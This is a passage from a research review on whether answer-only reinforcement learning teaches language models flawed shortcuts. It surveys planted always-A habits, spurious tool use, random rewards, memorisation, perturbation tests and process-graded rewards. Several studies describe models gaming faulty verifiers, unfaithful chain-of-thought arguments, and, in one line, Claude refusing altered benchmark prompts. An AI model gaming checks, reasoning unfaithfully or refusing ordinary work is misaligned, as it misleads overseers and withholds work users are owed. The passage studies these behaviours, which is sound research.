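The recovery experiment by Mishra and colleagues comes closest to a proper test of hardening. After 200 steps of training on shuffled questions, most always-A models did better on the mathematics test, and some did nearly as well as models that had never trained on the shortcut.

The researchers also gave the models 50 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry, computer science, logic and management. Copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on shuffled mathematics chose A on 24% to 32% of these, and copies trained on always-A mathematics chose it on 72% to 80%. After the corrective training, two of the three always-A copies still chose A about 84% of the time. Two copies of Llama 3.2-3B chose it 76% and 72% of the time.

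With 50 questions, a measured rate of 84% means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%. The correction may therefore have made no difference on these subjects, or a difference too small for the test to detect. The other copies' rates, 24% to 32%, are too far below 84% for the gap to be chance.

A more disturbing question offered two ways to earn a living, killing people or honest work. When killing was option A, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose it in 4% of 50 attempts before the always-A training, 84% after it and 70% after the correction. When the options were swapped, the model never chose killing at any stage. It was following the letter rather than a preference for killing, even on a question unrelated to mathematics.

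These results are the main evidence for hardening, but the corrective training covered only mathematics. The results on other subjects therefore show that the correction spread less widely than the shortcut had. Corrective training on biology or logic questions might have removed the habit there quickly, but nobody tried it.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with a model that chose A equally often but had never been rewarded for it. Any habit this strong would be slow to correct, however the model acquired it, because the model rarely chooses anything else.

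The strongest conclusion is that the shortcut can survive a correction that seems to have worked. A developer who checked only the mathematics score could think a model was fixed when it was still choosing A outside mathematics. The results are less informative about ordinary training sets, where few wrong rules give the right answer to every question.

### Correcting a shortcut early or late

*When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026) provides a second piece of evidence on hardening. Xu trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer questions about short video clips. To test whether the model used the order of events, Xu shuffled the frames and measured how often its answer stayed the same. With an ordinary answer-only reward, the share of unchanged answers rose from 75–78% to about 91%, mostly between training steps 16 and 24. A second run with a different random seed gave nearly the same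 result.

Xu then penalised correct answers that stayed the same when the frames were shuffled. Fifty steps of this training reduced the share to 60% when started before the sudden rise, but the share stayed between 78% and 88% when the training started after the model had settled into the shortcut.

The share was higher to begin with when the penalty started late, but it also fell by less, so the starting point doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, the shortcut wasn't permanent. In a longer run with the same penalty from the beginning, the share rose to about 89% before settling at 67%.

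At the strength Xu used, the penalty let the model increase its reward by getting some questions wrong, because a correct answer that didn't change earned a total of 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1. In the longer run, accuracy settled at 61%, compared with 82% without the penalty. Xu attributes the lower accuracy to the loss of answers that the model had reached without really watching, but the penalty may also have taught it to avoid correct answers. The study covers one model and one kind of penalty, and Xu presents it as a case study.

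### Cues that trigger the wrong tool

A planted shortcut can also change the steps a model takes without changing its answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an AI agent on 500 factual questions, which usually needed a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually needed the agent to run Python code. They added an irrelevant tag, such as a label resembling a web index entry, to every factual question. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

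After training, the researchers added the label to mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the agent searched the web for 40.1% of the problems with the label and 0.9% of those without it. Its accuracy was similar with the label (83.0%) and without it (84.4%). An agent can make a pointless search, ignore the results and still answer correctly, so an answer-only reward does little to discourage such searches.

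In other runs, the researchers added tags suggesting code to the mathematics problems, but this did not produce a similar habit of running code on factual questions. The agent had improved at the factual questions during training but hardly at all at the mathematics, so Yang and colleagues conclude that an agent forms such a shortcut only for a tool it has learned to use well. The meaning of the tag also mattered. When the researchers put the code tags on the factual questions instead, the tags increased searches on mathematics problems by at most 3.5 points. The label that looked like a web index probably worked so well because the model already associated such labels with searching.

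A faulty checker is another way to plant a shortcut. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes training runs that differed only in the program that checked the answers, and links the models' shortcuts to the reward they received. It also reports shortcuts on logic puzzles in GPT-5 and Olmo 3, which were trained with RLVR, and none in GPT-4 or Ministral models, which were not. The training runs are better evidence because the released models differ in many other ways.

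### Improvement from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward is completely corrupted, which should stop them from learning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards. Before training, the model answered 49.4% of the questions in MATH-500 correctly.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
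| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer written inside a box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models usually gained little from the wrong-answer and random rewards, and some got worse. The researchers suspected that the rewards brought out something Qwen had learned in pretraining.

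The paper calls one such habit code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a Python program in its solution and predicts the output, although it cannot run the program. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% after training with the random or wrong-answer rewards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 35% for those without it, or 28% by another figure in the paper. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training.

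In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute random rewards' tendency to favour code to GRPO's cap on the size of each change. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect with a cap of 20%. A word with probability 0.5 can rise only to 0.6 before the cap stops it. A word with probability 0.85 would have to pass 1.02 before the cap applied, which is impossible, so the cap never limits its rise. Random rewards push words up and down equally often, but the cap tilts the result towards words that were already likely. When Shao and colleagues removed the cap, random rewards no longer helped reliably, and individual runs improved or got worse by chance.

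In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation. They calculate that the cap's effect is too weak to teach the model anything useful, although it makes the model's output more predictable. They also find gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They argue that random rewards do less harm to a more accurate model because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be reinforced.

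### Were the answers already in memory?

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's pretraining data included the test questions. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. Neither model completed any questions from a newer set.

When Qwen was trained on freshly generated arithmetic, which it couldn't have memorised, accurate rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards gave no reliable benefit. The accurate reward gave partial credit for near misses, so it was more informative than an ordinary right-or-wrong check of the answer.

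Prompt format also explains part of Qwen's apparent improvement. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model scored much better without the chat template, the standard text placed around a question. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports a 19.4% gain from adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt. A model that starts with an unsuitable prompt can therefore improve substantially without learning any mathematics.

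In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorised answers inside the model. They copied internal signals from the trained Qwen model into the original and traced the recall of answers to a few middle layers. They could raise or lower the model's performance on questions it had probably seen before by strengthening or weakening certain signals in those layers. They did not find this mechanism in Llama.

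But memory can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains from random rewards on newly generated problems, using versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its training. Random rewards did little for versions from the main pretraining, but began to produce large gains when the model entered mid-training, a later stage with more carefully chosen and task-focused data.

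Mao and colleagues trained two versions of OLMo 2 on the same responses with the same random rewards, to rule out differences in the sampled answers. One version came from the end of pretraining and the other from early in mid-training. With responses written by the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points on average over 16 runs, while the earlier one gained 0.6. The later version's results varied enormously between runs, and its best run rose from 13.5% to 80%. Random rewards can sometimes bring out an ability that a model has but rarely uses, but they don't do so reliably.

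This helps explain why model families differ. Qwen had a useful coding habit and probably many memorised answers, while the finished Llama and OLMo models in the original experiments apparently had less for a random reward to bring out.

It also means that a procedure can spread without earning more reward than its rivals, which the simple two-procedure model doesn't allow. A common wrong rule could spread in the same way. But rewarding correct answers can work against a habit that often leads to wrong ones, as defenders of the answer check expect. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, wrote code in 92% of its answers, but was right only 39.9% of the time with code and 61.5% without it. Rewarding correct answers made the code less common, whereas random rewards did not.

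### Few examples and wrong answer keys

Real training sets may contain too few questions or some wrong answers. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested both problems in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* Trained on only eight mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved for about 300 steps before its reward levelled off, and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. Llama 3.2-3B reached its maximum reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points.

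Llama fit the eight questions but learned less that it could use elsewhere. An AI judge found that Llama's reasoning supported its correct answers much less often than Qwen's did. A fast rise in reward can therefore be a sign that a model is fitting its training questions without sound reasoning.

In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the correct answers with the wrong answer that the model gave most often. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science when up to 70% of the answers were wrong, while Llama's results got worse once half were wrong. Qwen did no better than Llama on puzzles about graphs, which are rare in pretraining data, so the difference depends on what a model has already learned about a subject.

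The wrong answers didn't teach Qwen bad mathematics, probably because they came from many different mistakes, so no single wrong rule earned rewards on most of the questions. The correct answers had sound methods in common. In the always-A experiment, by contrast, one simple rule earned the reward on every question.

Rahman and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and then on detailed reasoning for 43,500 problems, before reinforcement learning. The model could then learn from eight questions, or from a set with 70% wrong answers. Training on solutions to the same problems without the detailed reasoning mostly failed. The detailed reasoning made the model's later explanations support its answers more often, but it may have helped in other ways too.

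### Teaching a model a student's mistake

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, tried to teach models mistakes more realistic than a simple rule like "choose A", so that the models could imitate students for use in education. They wrote a program that generates linear equations with both correct solutions and solutions containing one of 20 misconceptions from research on students' errors. For example, a student who multiplies only the first term in a bracket turns 3(x + 2) = 12 into 3x + 2 = 12, and gets x = 10/3 instead of x = 2.

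The researchers trained three models to imitate these solutions. When the solutions included every step, the models learned many of the misconceptions from a few hundred examples each. A model trained on a single misconception also made the mistake on equations where it didn't belong. Adding correct solutions to the training set largely solved this, even with one correct solution for every four wrong ones.

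When the training examples contained only the final wrong answers, the models did not learn the misconceptions. They reproduced the expected mistakes less than 30% of the time, even after 1,600 examples of one misconception. For several misconceptions the rate was below 1%.

Benny looked for patterns in the answer key, and a child can develop a borrowing bug from two-column subtractions. In the practice-format experiments, even the layout of correct sums affected what children learned about the equals sign. But Liu and colleagues' models had hundreds of answers produced by one consistent rule and still didn't learn it. So an account of how a student could infer a wrong rule from answers is weak evidence that a language model would do the same.

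However, the models in this study learned by imitation, not from rewards. Reinforcement learning strengthens steps the model writes itself, so if the model already uses a wrong rule occasionally, the reward doesn't have to teach it the rule. The study makes it seem less likely that answer-only rewards create a complicated misconception from nothing, but it doesn't show whether they strengthen one the model already has.

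The models may also have learned which mistake to make but been unable to solve the equation in one step, without writing out the algebra. Training other copies on correct final answers alone would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

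## Transfer tests on altered problems

In a transfer test, researchers change a problem that a model can solve and see whether it can solve the new version. They use these tests on ordinary models because they usually don't know which shortcut to look for, as they would if they had planted one in training. Ideally, the new version is no harder than the original, but a suspected flawed procedure gives the wrong answer to it. A model that uses the flawed procedure should then score lower on the new version, while one with a sound procedure should score about the same on both. The leading models of 2026 mostly cope with changes to a problem's text, but some open models still fail badly when a small change leaves a problem with no solution.

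### New numbers or a new method

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) start from this problem. Ten people sit at a round table, and three of them are picked at random to give a presentation. What is the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats? There are 120 ways to pick three people from ten. In 10 of these, the three sit in consecutive seats, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the answer is 1/12.

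With twelve people, the same method gives 12/220, or 3/55. A model that had only memorised the answer 1/12 would get this wrong, but one that had learned the method would get it right, even if its training hadn't taught it when the method applies.

Huang and colleagues kept the ten people but had the three present in a set order, with the second presenter sitting next to both the first and the third. The three still have to sit together, but the second presenter must also be in the middle, which is true of a third of the seatings that put them together. The correct answer is therefore 1/36, while the old method still gives 1/12.

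A simple perturbation changes a problem but leaves the original solution method valid, while a hard perturbation makes that method invalid. Changing only the numbers can occasionally make a method invalid too. For example, the "make it negative" rule gives the right answer to (-8) - (-5), which is -3, but the wrong answer to (-5) - (-8), which is 3.

### Mazur's circuits

The physicist Eric Mazur describes a related test in *Confessions of a converted lecturer*. He was satisfied with his teaching at Harvard until 1990, when he tested his students on basic ideas about force. One student asked whether to answer the way Mazur had taught them or the way the student really thought.

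In a 1991 exam, Mazur set two questions on electric circuits. One was a standard calculation with two batteries and several resistors, in which students had to set up and solve two equations. The other showed three identical bulbs connected in a row to a battery, with a switch that lets the current bypass the third bulb. Students had to say what happens when the switch closes, without calculating anything. The third bulb goes out, and because the circuit now has less resistance, the battery supplies more current and the other two bulbs get brighter.

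The students averaged 4.9 out of 10 on the bulb question and 6.9 on the calculation, though most physicists would find the bulb question easier. For 52% of students, the two scores were within three points of each other. Another 39% did substantially worse on the bulb question, and 9% did substantially worse on the calculation. Some students got full marks for the calculation and zero for the bulb question.

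The averages are hard to compare because one misunderstanding could lead a student to get several of the five parts of the bulb question wrong. The wrong answers are better evidence. Over 40% of the students believed that the battery's current would stay the same and split between the two paths, and many of them still solved the equations correctly.

Those equations are valid for any batteries and resistors, but the students couldn't apply the same physics to an unfamiliar question. Checking their answers to standard calculations would not have revealed this, though it would not have rewarded a false rule either.

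Mazur then began building his lectures around short conceptual questions that students discussed with their neighbours. When he reused his 1985 final exam in 1991, the average rose from 62.7 to 69.4. The two groups were different students, but there is no sign here that spending time on concepts lowered their marks on standard problems.

### Altered problems in 2026

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested eight models on AIME problems whose text had been altered in 13 ways. The frontier models were largely unaffected, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Accuracy for some open models fell by up to 54% on average and by up to 100% on particular changes. But the changes scrambled only the text, not the mathematics, so any method that solved the original problem would still work. A model that refuses or misreads a prompt gets a lower score, but that doesn't show that its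 method is flawed.

The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition to identify when models' reasoning is fragile, includes a more demanding change. Experts altered olympiad-style problems so that they had no solution, and the correct response was to say so. Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 10% on one problem, and Qwen3-8B's fell by the same amount on another. The organisers picked these examples to show that the alterations can work, so they are not typical.

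Answer-only rewards could encourage models to answer problems that have no answer. If every training question has an answer, a model never loses reward by assuming that one exists and is never rewarded for reporting that there is none. An unsolvable problem would be the first on which that assumption led to a wrong response. But a model could also fail because it overlooked the contradiction that makes the problem unsolvable.

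*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) describes an attempt to predict which solved problems a model will fail once they are rewritten. A problem that the model always solves is labelled "robust" if accuracy falls by no more than 10 percentage points on the worst of seven kinds of rewrite, and "spurious" if it falls by at least 25. Because the rewrites include typos, irrelevant details and unsolvable versions, a problem can be labelled "spurious" even if the model solved the original by a sound method.

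Taking the worst of seven results also exaggerates the effect of chance. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving any version of a problem and gets the original right ten times out of ten. If it then tries each of the seven kinds of rewrite ten times, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least three times on one of them, which is enough for the label "spurious".

### How earlier models failed

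*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 grade-school math problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each. Changing only the names and numbers seemed to make the problems harder for models. Another test added a detail that sounds relevant but isn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

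| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning. The drops in accuracy caused by new names and numbers are weak evidence for this. A score of 96% on 100 problems has a margin of error of about four points, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that these drops are not statistically significant under a test that some critics prefer. The irrelevant details lowered accuracy far more, and a wrong answer like 185 shows how the model used them.

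For *MATH-Perturb*, twelve PhD students wrote a simple and a hard variation of each of 279 difficult competition problems. Every variation had a different answer from the original.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
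| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath-13B had probably memorised many of the original problems. Its score fell from 32.3% to 7.3% after a simple change to problems from a public training set, but stayed about the same on problems from the matching test set (5.2% and 7.8%). By contrast, o1-mini's score didn't fall after a simple change, so memorised answers can't explain its 16-point drop on the hard versions.

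Those versions also require more difficult mathematics, which could explain the drop even if the models' procedures were sound. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 wrong answers from each of two models, on hard versions of problems that the model could otherwise solve. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, which includes using the old method without checking that it still applied. For o1-mini, that is about 8% of all the hard problems, though this is a rough estimate based on 20 cases.

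Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the round-table problem correctly in 10 of 20 attempts. Three of its ten wrong answers came from treating the new condition as the old one. Much like the model in the earlier subtraction example, it had a sound method but used it only some of the time.

Huang and colleagues also found that showing a model the original problem and its solution could lower its score on the hard version. The hard version was the same with or without the example, so the familiar method, rather than extra difficulty, caused the drop. However, they did not compare models before and after answer-only training, so the habit of reusing a familiar method may have come from pretraining or from imitating worked solutions.

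### Carrying mathematics over to other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled comparison of two ways to train Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. They trained one copy with answer-only rewards and another to imitate a stronger model's solutions (supervised fine-tuning). They then tested both on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as science and programming, and on tasks such as conversation and following instructions.

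| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitating solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Answer-only rewards | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The paper gives 60.0 as the answer-only model's average for other reasoning, but the model's four scores average 51.0. Even with the lower figure, answer-only training transferred better than imitation to other tasks, especially those that need little reasoning. It also changed the model's outputs and internal signals less, which may be why the model kept more of its other abilities.

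Some of these changes probably reflect the format of the answers. On a planning test, the score rose from 10.7 to over 65 after either kind of training, although neither included any planning problems. The untrained model may often have failed to answer in the required format. The imitating model's drop from 10.0 to 1.7 on conversational questions could have a similar cause.

Huan and colleagues also calculate a transferability index, which divides a model's relative improvement on other tasks by its relative improvement in mathematics. The index can be misleading when the improvement in mathematics is small. A model that imitated solutions without long reasoning scored 741.5 on the index for other reasoning tasks, against 79.6 for the answer-only model, because it improved very little in mathematics and its planning score rose more than sixfold.

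The experiment is evidence that answer-only rewards can teach something beyond the training questions. It is weaker evidence about flawed reasoning, since the researchers judged only final answers. They had also kept only the stronger model's solutions that reached correct answers, so solutions with flawed reasoning but correct answers could have influenced both copies. Bad habits can also carry over, as the habit of choosing option A did.

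### The "Illusion of Thinking" puzzles

Another way to alter a problem is to make it bigger. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, did this with four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The method is the same for any number of disks, but the shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ - 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

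Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks but began to fail at around eight. On every puzzle, the accuracy of all the reasoning models fell to nearly zero once the puzzle was large enough. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

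*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the experiment for the models' failures. At about 10 tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 disks doesn't fit within the limit of 64,000 tokens, and some models stopped early and wrote that the list was getting too long. Some of the River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people share a small boat, had no solution. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they were highly accurate. However, he ran only a few trials, and the program is a standard textbook example that the models may have remembered.

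*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) also attributed the collapse to the experiment and called it an "agentic gap" rather than a limit on reasoning.

The Apple researchers removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the largest towers from a later version of their paper, and their main result still held. The eight-disk solution takes 255 moves and only about 2,550 tokens, yet the models typically made their first wrong move at around move 40. A length limit can cut off a list of moves, but it doesn't explain an error that early.

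Small slips are a better explanation. As *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) points out, even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 makes failure nearly certain on a long enough task. If every move has the same chance of error, these are the chances of a perfect solution:

| Chance of error per move | 5 disks | 8 disks | 10 disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 77% | 36% |
| 1% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% |

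Accuracy can therefore collapse even if the model stays equally reliable on each move. But a constant error rate doesn't fit all of Apple's results. An error rate of 0.2% would let a model solve five disks 94% of the time and eight disks 60% of the time, yet Claude's attempts at eight disks were nearly all wrong. It also made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. On River Crossing, it failed on a puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples.

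An example in *BeyondBench* (2025) shows how a model can lose track of a puzzle. On a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves, then put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It continued with illegal moves, and at move 63 its output declared the puzzle solved, although a solution takes at least 127 moves. To analyse such failures, *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the correct strategy and has it write down the position after every move, which distinguishes wrong moves from errors in recording the position. It also compares writing the whole solution at once with making one move at a time.

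Newer models have overcome these failures. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses a simple task to measure how many steps a model can carry out in one turn, and reports 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5's figure exceeds the 2,047 moves needed for eleven disks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reports a perfect solution with over a million moves. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, attributed Apple's results to a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have.

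The puzzle results did not show that answer-only rewards caused the failures. Apple also tested versions of Claude and DeepSeek without the extra training in reasoning, and these did worse on most puzzles of medium difficulty.

### Finding the cause of a failure

A lower score on an altered problem can have several causes, and each calls for a different check.

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
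| The model memorised the original question | Make a simple change that alters the answer, or use newly written questions |
| The arithmetic became harder | Keep the numbers in the same range, or test the arithmetic separately |
| The solution was too long | Find the first wrong step, or ask for a program instead |
| The model lost track partway through | Provide the method and ask for one step at a time |
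| The model used a flawed procedure | Work out that procedure's answer in advance and see whether the model gives it |

The last check is the most direct and resembles how Brown and VanLehn diagnosed subtraction bugs. On the round-table problem, an answer of 1/12 points to the old method, while 1/35 would suggest a slip. Most studies report only how far accuracy fell. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) criticises them for this and for making each change at only one strength. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) describes a test with six levels of change to the numbers. If arithmetic is the problem, errors should increase steadily as the numbers get harder.

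*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) describes asking a model "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" The questions are equally hard, and a model that answers yes to both must be wrong once. Models sometimes did this systematically and wrote a plausible argument each time. The rate was as high as 13% in one commercial model, but only 0.37% in DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning.

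### When a model passes

Passing a transfer test rules out only the flawed procedures that would have failed it. A model that answers 1/36 to the altered round-table problem hasn't used the old method, but it may have guessed, remembered the published test or found another shortcut. According to Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models could use superficial shortcuts to do well on visual puzzles designed to test reasoning.

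Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University told the magazine that reasoning models probably don't learn general algorithms. He thinks they approximately retrieve patterns from their training data, and that newer models succeed on longer problems because they have been trained on more examples. OpenAI's solution to a famous open problem in May 2026 can't have been a memorised answer, because nobody had solved it before. Kambhampati's idea allows for this, since a model could combine familiar steps in a new way, but that flexibility makes the idea hard to test.

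Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, cares about how reliably an AI system can apply an algorithm, whether or not anyone calls this reasoning. Transfer tests can measure this reliability, as long as the altered problems cover many different ways a method can fail.

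## Trials of rewards that grade the working

If answer-only rewards cause flawed reasoning, a reward that also depends on the working should reduce it. Ren and colleagues recommend such a reward because, when only the answer counts, guessing is always better than giving up, which earns nothing. Several teams have compared models trained with and without feedback on their working. The working behind correct answers was usually sounder with feedback, though the size of the improvement varied widely. But models can exploit a weak grader, and a good grader costs far more than an answer key.

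### The first direct comparison

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained copies of a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on GSM8K, the collection of grade-school word problems. One copy got feedback only on its answers. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those with the right answer, and repeated the cycle up to five times. A second copy learned to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K, which gave it feedback on every step, though imitation isn't a reward. A third copy imitated the human solutions first and then trained on its own correct answers.

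The researchers tested each copy on new problems, using its most common answer from 96 attempts at each problem. For each copy, human annotators then looked for wrong steps in 200 solutions that had reached the correct answer.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
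| Imitation, then feedback on answers | 20.2% | 12.1% |

The first two copies were about equally accurate, but the first made many more mistakes on the way to its correct answers. The rates are uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The first copy's rate of 19.8% would fall to 7.9% if both annotators had to find a mistake, and rise to 31.7% if one was enough.

The third copy's results suggest that the feedback on answers may not have caused the difference. Its rate of flawed reasoning was only 0.7 points higher than that of the copy that stopped at imitation, and the gap was not statistically significant. The first copy had seen only five worked examples in its prompt, so it may have started with worse reasoning. Uesato and colleagues did not measure how often its reasoning was flawed before training, so nobody knows whether training made its reasoning better or worse.

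Some of the flaws were also only in the wording. In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, a method that would work with any numbers, but explained the second step by writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models to grade the steps. One was trained on human judgements of each step, and another only on whether each solution's final answer was right. The second model agreed with the human judgements of steps 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model could recognise a good step more easily than it could work out the answer.

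Training against this grader instead of the answer key cut the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. In both cases, the grader also picked the final solution. So a grader can learn something about sound reasoning from answers alone. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may depend on the subject, because wrong steps rarely lead to right answers in mathematics. A grader trained mostly on problems where a wrong rule happens to give the right answer would have no basis for rejecting that rule.

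### Choosing solutions by their steps

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and many more labels. People judged 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. A grader trained on these judgements estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied the probabilities to score the whole solution. When this grader chose the best of many solutions to each problem, 78.2% of its choices had the right answer. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on final answers.

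The researchers did not use the grader to train the model that wrote the solutions, so these results show only that the grader was better at choosing among solutions. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* adds that nobody knew how well the results would carry over to other subjects.

In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues measured the harm done by solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. They trained one set of small graders on labels from the answer key and another on labels from their large step grader. The large grader gave one verdict on each solution and could reject flawed reasoning even when the answer was right. The second set chose better solutions than the first. A third set, which learned the verdict on each step, did better still. Mislabelling flawed solutions as correct therefore explains only part of the advantage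 of grading steps, because knowing where a mistake occurs also helps.

### A mark scheme for every problem

Mang and colleagues tested a reward based on mark schemes, like those examiners use for students. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point scheme for each problem. The scheme had to be fair to any valid method, but it could require specific steps, such as checking that x isn't 0 before dividing by it. A small model then learned to mark solutions as Gemini would.

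The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems for 200 steps, rewarding one for the mark its working received and the other only for its final answer. They then gave each copy up to 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem. The chance that at least one attempt had the right answer and passed Gemini's check of the reasoning (Verified Pass@1024) was 26.7% for the answer-only copy and 62.6% for the copy whose working was marked. Ordinary pass@1024, which counts any right answer, was also higher for the second copy, at about 84% compared with 58%.

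The kinds of flaw changed too. Miracle Steps, in which the right result appears without support from the working, fell by 71%.

| Flaw in solutions with correct answers | Answer-only reward | Mark-scheme reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle Steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Mang and colleagues attribute the increase in harmless errors to longer solutions, which offer more chances for small mistakes. An answer-only reward would not penalise these errors either, but they are less worrying than a jump to a remembered answer.

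The improvement on AIME is large, but there are only 30 problems, so it amounts to about 11 more solved with sound reasoning. With so many attempts, even a careful judge will pass some flawed solutions. In the earlier comparison with human annotators, Gemini missed 3% of the flawed solutions. If a model reached the right answer by flawed reasoning in 50 attempts at one problem, and Gemini's errors were independent, Gemini would pass at least one of them 78% of the time. Such errors inflate both copies' scores, possibly more for the copy with more correct answers.

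Gemini wrote the mark schemes, supplied the example marks and judged the results. Mang and colleagues compared its judgements with human ones and found no bias towards the copy of the model trained with mark schemes. A harder issue is that mark schemes have two advantages over an answer key, either of which could account for some of the improvement. They carry some information from Gemini about how to solve the problems, and they give partial credit, so the model can learn from a problem even when all its answers are wrong.

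The researchers would have to let Gemini grade the solutions directly to separate the effect of the schemes from Gemini's ability. They estimate that direct grading would take about 200 calls to Gemini per problem, compared with one to write a scheme, and they could not afford it. They used a small grader instead, and 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were flawed.

### Filtering the training examples

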